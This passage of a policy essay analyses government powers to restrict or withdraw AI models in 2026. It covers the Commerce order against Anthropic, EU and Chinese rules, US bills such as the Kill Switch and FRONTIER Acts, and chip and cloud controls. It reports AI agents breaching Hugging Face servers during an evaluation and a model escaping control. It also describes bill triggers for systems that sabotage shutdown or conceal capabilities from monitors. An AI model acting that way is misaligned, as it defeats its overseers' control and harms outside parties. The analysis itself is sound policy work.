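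Rozenshtein describes another argument that avoids the problem of release. A model's answer clearly reaches the user, and it might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. But on this argument only such answers are exports, so Commerce could justify banning all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them. Rozenshtein adds that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and didn't identify which controlled items the answers would help anyone build. The argument would therefore support a narrower order better than this one.

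**Release as export.** If using a model did release controlled technology, the deemed-export rule would treat that release as an export even when the foreign user is in the United States. According to the essay, Congress has in effect accepted BIS's authority to make that rule. But the rule also creates a difficulty for Commerce, because it counts access by a Canadian as an export to Canada, which section 744.22 does not list.

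Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a military intelligence risk, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a Canadian name, and that a company unable to check nationality cannot block only the citizens of certain countries. That is a reasonable argument for restricting anonymous accounts, but a much weaker one for restricting foreign employees of companies Anthropic already knows. Commerce exempted those employees two weeks later.

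The order was also poorly suited to the problem. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have exploited the failure as easily as a foreign criminal, but the order itself left Americans free to use the model. Commerce may have used export controls mainly because they were a quick way to restrict the models.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also argued that no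 existing export category covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Legion dropped its suit within days of the order's end (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The court therefore never decided whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce could use the same theory again. A future order might also escape review, because 18 days is very little time for a court to decide a new question of law, though that is long enough to hurt a small company that depends on the model.

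Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what technical evaluations supported the order and whether Commerce had applied the same standard to other models. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June. Lutnick partly lifted the restriction that day, but no public reply is known.

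### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the model could do and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved.

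OpenAI received no public order, so its customers had nothing obvious to challenge in court. But OpenAI had just seen how quickly Commerce could shut down a competitor's models, and Ghaffary and Eastland write that it acted under pressure from the administration. The order against Anthropic may therefore have influenced other companies without Commerce having to send them a letter.

### Weighing the order

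Commerce issued the order about a day after Amazon's warning, and Anthropic cut off access the same night. That speed could have been valuable if someone had been about to misuse a dangerous jailbreak. But defenders lost access along with possible attackers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown reduced the cyber capabilities of US allies around the world.

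The public evidence for the order was thin. Before the shutdown, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. CAISI could have compared Fable 5 with other models before the order, and a rough comparison need not have taken long. On the night of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models showed the same level of ability.

Whether that comparison matters depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches:

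- An incremental-risk approach restricts a model only if it adds significantly to what an adversary can already do. Controls are rare, but officials need detailed, current knowledge of other models, and they may act too late.
- A capability-based approach restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. This is easier to administer and can prevent irreversible harm, but it could cover almost every frontier model.

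Anthropic's evidence matters a lot if restrictions are based on incremental risk, but very little if they are based on capability. However, if Commerce was basing its restrictions on capability, it should also have restricted GPT-5.5, which stayed available.

Due process was poor as well. Lutnick sent the order privately and without details of the security concern, and Anthropic had no formal chance to answer before it took effect. Some secrecy and speed may be justified, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers and waiting for a hearing could give them time. Officials could still have shown Anthropic the evidence in confidence and arranged a quick review by someone outside the department. Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

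Commerce treated Anthropic differently from its competitors, and the company's quarrel with the administration makes the reason hard to judge. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reports that in July a federal judge appeared unconvinced that the designation rested on a credible threat. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security.

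Officials might have had an innocent reason to worry more about a bypass of Fable 5 than about one of GPT-5.5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. With a published threshold, it would be easier to check whether this was the reason, and every developer would know in advance whether its model was covered. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create such a threshold under a temporary category in its control list, once it has worked out which technical features cause concern.

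The order was least clear about how it would end. Lutnick imposed it "until further notice", and the only formal remedy was to apply for licences that BIS reviews under a presumption of denial. In practice, Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating, building a classifier and making promises about future models. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but he didn't publish a test that they had passed. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. After Commerce lifted the controls on both models, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

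## Legal powers to order a model restricted or withdrawn

Lutnick used export law against Anthropic because it was available, although Congress had not written it for AI models. The alternative is a standing power, which is a statute that sets out in advance who can issue which orders, what they must find first, and how the orders can be appealed. The European Union has had one since August 2026. China has a narrower one, and members of the US Congress have proposed several.

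The most important part of a legal power to restrict or withdraw a model is what officials must find before they can use it. Proof of harm often comes too late to prevent the harm, but officials who need only a suspicion can also shut down a company for bad reasons.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, its term for models that can do many different tasks, since August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. Its powers form a sequence:

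1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can do this if the information it received wasn't enough, or to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. It can ask for access to the model and its source code.
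3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the rules, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing information, access or a requested measure can each lead to a fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but the Commission cannot itself switch a model off. The threat of a fine makes a developer carry out the measures. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

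Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition, so the text requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

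The Commission can also settle a case through negotiation. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests any measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Anthropic restored access to its models in June through a similar negotiation, but its promises to the US government did not become part of a formal decision.

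The Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which leaves a significant gap for the kind of incident that troubled OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI to withdraw a model from European customers much more easily than it could ask OpenAI to stop training one.

Forkast reports that the Commission has sent Article 91 information requests, the first step in using these powers, to more than 30 AI companies. No request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is publicly known.

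### Suspension in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets the penalty, regulators can warn it and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

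The rules mainly cover content and services, and intervention depends on a breach of them rather than on a measured level of dangerous capability. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public, so, like the EU's powers, they would be of little use in an accident during training.

### What the June executive order compels

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A bad result would not by itself give officials the power to stop a model's release. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it generally needs authority from a statute to impose duties on companies.

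A voluntary review can still have some force. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request later that month, after watching Commerce shut down a competitor. But that pressure came from a different law, and a developer that refused the request would not have violated the executive order. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September is also voluntary.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

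The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

Coverage depends on two tests. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

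The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its functions or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their 2023 plan, which has much the same options.

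The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or someone else does;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
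- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, although Crowell & Moring summarise the trigger as certain catastrophic incidents. Read literally, the fourth kind is so broad that it could cover an agent that pursues the wrong goal while booking a flight. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

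A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, tell users where possible, and preserve the model's weights and activity records. Investigators need those records to find out what went wrong.

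The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

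The bill's biggest weakness is probably that an order has no expiry date and the Secretary doesn't have to specify what the company must do to end it. Lutnick's order had the same problem. The bill's emergency power also begins oddly late. The Secretary is to consider safeguards that apply when there is a credible risk of an incident, but can use the emergency power only after an incident has happened.

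### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the breach.

The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation that prompted them to look for advanced ways of breaking into computers, so OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test.

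The counterargument is that the test was no longer controlled. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers, and they weren't simulated. This seems the better reading of "red-teaming". However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase.

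The other reason is that the attack involved an unreleased model as well as OpenAI's GPT, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company offers to others and earns money from. This could mean that each model must pass that test separately, which would exclude the unreleased one. It could also mean that OpenAI's commercial models make it a covered company and the bill then applies to all its expensive systems, including the unreleased one.

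Even then, officials would have to show that a covered incident had occurred. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into computers, so it is debatable whether they pursued an unintended goal or pursued an intended goal against an unintended target. An incident that began during training, like the one at OpenAI in September, would avoid some of the argument about testing but not the argument about unreleased models.

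Congress could fix most of this by ending the testing exclusion when a model affects any system outside the test, and by expressly including unreleased models in the definition of covered technology. But an order would have added little in July, because OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and moved to contain them, while the bill's reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August. The power would matter more if a company found such a breach and let it continue.

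The bill would probably not have covered the June dispute either, because a person can jailbreak and misuse a model that has not resisted a shutdown, concealed anything or escaped its developer's control.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if nothing had gone wrong yet. This power would cover the training and testing systems where most of the 2026 incidents happened, with no exemption for tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on the same day as the Kill Switch Act.

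The emergency power applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the company's revenue. In return, the danger must be much greater than under the Kill Switch Act. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

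- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face breach clearly took the second form, but it is much less clear whether it showed an imminent risk of damage on this scale. So the breach could easily meet the Kill Switch Act's trigger, but that Act might not cover the model. The FRONTIER Act does cover the model, though its trigger might not be met.

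An order would go through two stages, provisional and final. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The Secretary must explain in writing any decision to skip this step. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lapses after 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

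Each order must state the criteria for ending it. The Secretary must lift the order once those criteria are met or the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days when a developer applies to have it lifted. None of the other US proposals is this clear about when an order ends.

To see what difference this would make, suppose Commerce had used the FRONTIER Act against Fable 5 on 12 June, without notice, and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day:

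| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The provisional order takes effect |
| 13 June | Anthropic applies for a hearing and for the order to be lifted |
| By 27 June | Commerce decides whether to lift the order |
| By 13 July | Commerce holds the hearing and rules; it must show adequate evidence for the order |
| By 20 July | The provisional order lapses, unless Commerce has issued a final one |

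Anthropic would have received a written explanation, a list of conditions and the information Commerce had relied on. Commerce would also have had to claim that Fable 5 threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, which would have been hard to support with a few known software flaws.

But the courts would have been no quicker. The bill bars them from reviewing a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds, and Commerce lifted the real order after 18 days. The hearing is also open only to the developer, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would have had no part in it.

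Anthropic's comparison with other models might not have helped it under the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already accessible, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so evidence that GPT-5.5 gave the same answer would not meet that exclusion. Anthropic could still argue that help from several public models is "publicly available", a phrase the definition uses elsewhere without the same limit.

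The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would prevent some orders like the one in June, but not necessarily one issued for the same reason. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. If a future Secretary gave that reason without mentioning catastrophic risk, a court would have to decide whether it was the real one.

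An order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, and it binds anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it. Each violation can cost up to $10 million per day, and a wilful one can lead to up to 10 years in prison.

The bill would give the Secretary a source of warnings besides the company. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with continuing access to their records. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Slow discovery made the summer's incidents worse, and this requirement could help if the verifiers notice what the developer has missed.

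### Compulsory testing and an outright ban

An older U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

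The bill's only condition for release is that the developer take part in the programme, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the results were terrible. The Secretary of Energy could recommend containment measures but could not order a recall. If a company stopped cooperating after release, the ban on deployment would put pressure on it to withdraw the model, but it could end the violation by cooperating again. The programme would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

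Under the proposal, testing would be a first step. The Energy Department would have a year to recommend permanent rules, which could include licensing. It would also prepare options for preventing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks), and these could go as far as nationalisation.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, describes their bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

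This would mostly pause development, but it could also affect models already in use. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say the best models of 2026 already meet this definition. If the agency agreed, it would have to supervise their destruction. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, such as the ability to accelerate AI research or to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. These would be easier to test, but a jailbroken or badly trained model might meet them without being superintelligent in the ordinary sense.

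| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Stated criteria, the end of the danger, or expiry after 45 or 90 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Failure to take part in testing | Secretary of Energy runs the tests; the ban on deployment applies automatically | Taking part |
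| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced development, or a model that counts as superintelligent | Congress, then a new agency | For the pause, new rules and reviews; for the ban, nothing |

Only the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would let an official single out one dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act is better designed for this because its orders expire and it covers internal use. The Kill Switch Act's one important advantage is that it would require companies to build and maintain the means of shutting a system down before anyone needs them. Working shutdown measures can't be taken for granted, as OpenAI found in September when its automatic stop failed.

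### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act in this Congress, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post that month, which should help him in the new Congress even if he fails in this one.

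Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would displace much of the legislation California, New York and Illinois have passed. Her revised outline would override only weaker state laws. It would also make developers disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors, and submit it to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

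Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in September. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Hawley is one obvious candidate. Sanders and Casar have a harder task, because they are asking for much more in their bill and few members of Congress publicly support it. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored it, is planning a separate bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement.

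The main obstacle is President Trump, who in September called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, including 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats have. Trump might accept a narrow shutdown power more readily than broad regulation, since his administration has already shut down two models without such a power. But the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress even on which core ideas should go into a final bill.

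### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei set out a broader power in his essay of 30 November. He wants legislation with five elements, which Common Dreams (2026) describes as follows:

- Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
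- Companies may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
- Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Unlike under most existing law, restrictions would begin before release. If the government could block a model at each point where Amodei wants a risk assessment, it could stop a training run or a company's use of its own model as well as a public launch. Such a power would cover Astra during its development and the model that escaped in September. It would also go further than the FRONTIER Act, because officials could act on a judgement that a model was unsafe without finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

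The strength of the power would depend on details that only a bill can settle, such as whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. That choice would decide what happens when tests are inconclusive, so it might matter more than the wording of any threshold.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, said that the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In response to demands for a full stop, Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so good rules can reduce it without ending development. These arguments are stronger against a ban than against Yoon's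 objection, because a company could wait 90 days after each model and still speed up if each new model shortened the remaining work by more than 90 days.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They call this regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry comes to control its regulator. Here the regulator might instead depend on the industry's tests because nobody has better ones.

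Embedded evaluators would help with this, since they could see what a company leaves out of its reports, but they would not solve it if the underlying science is missing. A ban on superintelligence has much the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide which models count. Only a halt to all frontier development, perhaps above a fixed amount of computing power, avoids judging individual models, and it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones.

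Others may worry that officials would use the power arbitrarily, and the June order is the best evidence for that concern. Commerce restricted one company, which was already fighting the administration in court, and left comparable models available. A permanent power to block "unsafe" models could make such treatment easier to impose and harder to challenge. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk with written findings, a hearing, expiry dates and reports to Congress. Those protections could be added to Amodei's broader power too, but a vague standard would still give officials wide discretion. A stricter standard would limit that discretion, but critics like Yoon would see the power as weaker.

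Anthropic's own lobbying is a further reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but said that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei says one of his top priorities will be legislation based on his five principles, with states largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills. To test this, he proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

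## Control through chips, data centres and cloud services

A law that lets officials restrict a model depends on the developer to carry out the restriction. Governments can also control the computers that frontier models need, which could work even if the developer refuses.

Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips called AI accelerators. These are expensive physical objects, so nobody can copy them like a file of model weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of these chips. Few companies can make them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) estimates that there are dozens of relevant factories, and those factories depend on machines from a handful of suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML.

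Governments and companies can use this hardware to restrict AI in four ways:

| Mechanism | How it works | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | A seller needs a licence to supply certain chips, or may not supply them at all | In force; Congress is close to tightening them |
| Customer checks and termination by cloud providers | The owner of a data centre checks who its customers are and cuts off those who break the rules | Providers can do this under their contracts; a general legal duty is only a proposal |
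| Limits on remote access | A company needs a licence before certain foreign customers can use its chips over the internet | In force for large amounts of computing power outside the United States; a broader bill has passed only the House |
| Functions built into chips | A chip reports its location, or stops working without a valid licence | Tracking software exists and may become compulsory; licences that expire had no working prototype in 2025 |

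### Training a model and running one

Several US rules and bills set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The FRONTIER Act uses it, and so did the Biden administration's export rule on model weights, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

The US government rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives 15,832 TPP for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so suppose that only 40% of this capacity does useful work. Each chip then performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and a 100-day run needs about 29,000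 chips:

- The run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip.
- There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days.
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 29,000 chips.

A developer willing to wait a whole year would still need about 8,000.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with one trillion parameters (weights), each stored in one byte, takes up about 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, enough to hold the model with 128 GB left for the text it is processing. The training run would need about 3,600 such servers.

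A large training run is far easier to find and stop than a single running copy of a model. The run needs a huge purchase of chips, a lot of electricity and months of work, and authorities can stop it by shutting down one or a few sites. A copy can run on a single server in an ordinary server room, and if someone shuts that server down, anyone with another copy of the weights can start again elsewhere. One server couldn't serve millions of customers, but it might be enough for a small group of attackers.

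Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency if it is confined to data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could shut it down once it has spread to personal computers. The last resorts they suggest studying include cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

### Limits on chip sales

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since the early 2020s, but it has not tightened the restrictions steadily. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Congress now wants to prevent sales of anything better. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. A few days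 earlier, Lau and colleagues described the ban as permanent. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that an earlier version of the bill instead gave Congress 30 days to block individual licences.

A second bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines. US officials would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then extend American controls to foreign companies. Toolmakers would also need permission to service restricted machines they have already sold to China. Because the machines need maintenance, this part of the bill comes closest to withdrawing access that China already has.

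A ban on sales, by contrast, only affects future purchases. A company that bought 29,000 chips last year can still use them, so the ban can limit how many powerful models a country trains later but cannot stop one that is already running.

By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach both bills to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

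### What cloud providers can see and stop

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could restrict access much faster than a ban on chip sales could. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues also compare these duties to those of banks, which already have to identify their customers and stop illegal payments.

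A provider knows what it bills each customer and how heavily its machines are used. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell training from ordinary use and to measure the computing power each consumes, without reading the customer's data. A provider could therefore notice a training run on 29,000 chips. But without access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what data the customer was training on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. Customers might also disguise their work.

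A 2023 executive order would have made US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend these duties to cover American customers and to add verification and enforcement.

The plan works less well when the developer and the provider are the same company or close partners. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres. Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic and is a major investor in it, yet Amazon warned the government about Fable 5. A provider with money at stake may therefore sometimes report a problem, but no rule required Amazon to do so. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company uses its own data centres, though a company that reports on itself needs outside inspection.

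They also warn that strict rules in one country could push AI work to countries with weaker ones.

### How quickly a supplier can cut off a customer

Anthropic's June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took only hours and covered every customer, including any who used the models through another company's cloud platform.

OpenAI planned a much slower cut-off after SpaceX bought Cursor, an AI coding tool. The $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. The 76 days' notice was the longest its contract provided for. There is no known public confirmation that the cut-off took effect on that date.

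OpenAI decided to pull its models from Cursor because SpaceX had acquired it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, which it had not yet released. SpaceX competes with OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was about safety.

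Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had until the shutoff date but would get no future ones, so OpenAI withheld Astra immediately while giving Cursor's users time to adjust. This seems sensible when the worry is about the next model, but it would not help against a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

The cut-off was also narrow. It ended one company's contract, but Cursor's customers could still use OpenAI's models or a competitor's. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic. OpenAI told users they could keep using its models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or by installing its coding assistant, Codex, inside Cursor. IBTimes Australia reports that they could also go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic said it would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

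### Renting chips from abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies appeared to be able to rent the most advanced US chips, which they could not lawfully buy. Data centres in countries such as Malaysia bought the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. On 19 November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, introduced a rule to restrict such rentals.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of such companies, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a middleman.

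A company would need 758 H100s to exceed the limit. With 757, it would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But 757 H200s, in servers of eight, could hold 94 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The limit therefore does much more to prevent frontier training than to prevent the use of a dangerous model that already exists.

The rule counts linked data centres together, even if the only link is digital, so a developer cannot easily split one training run among several small sites. It would be easier to run separate copies of a model at unlinked sites, because the copies don't need to communicate.

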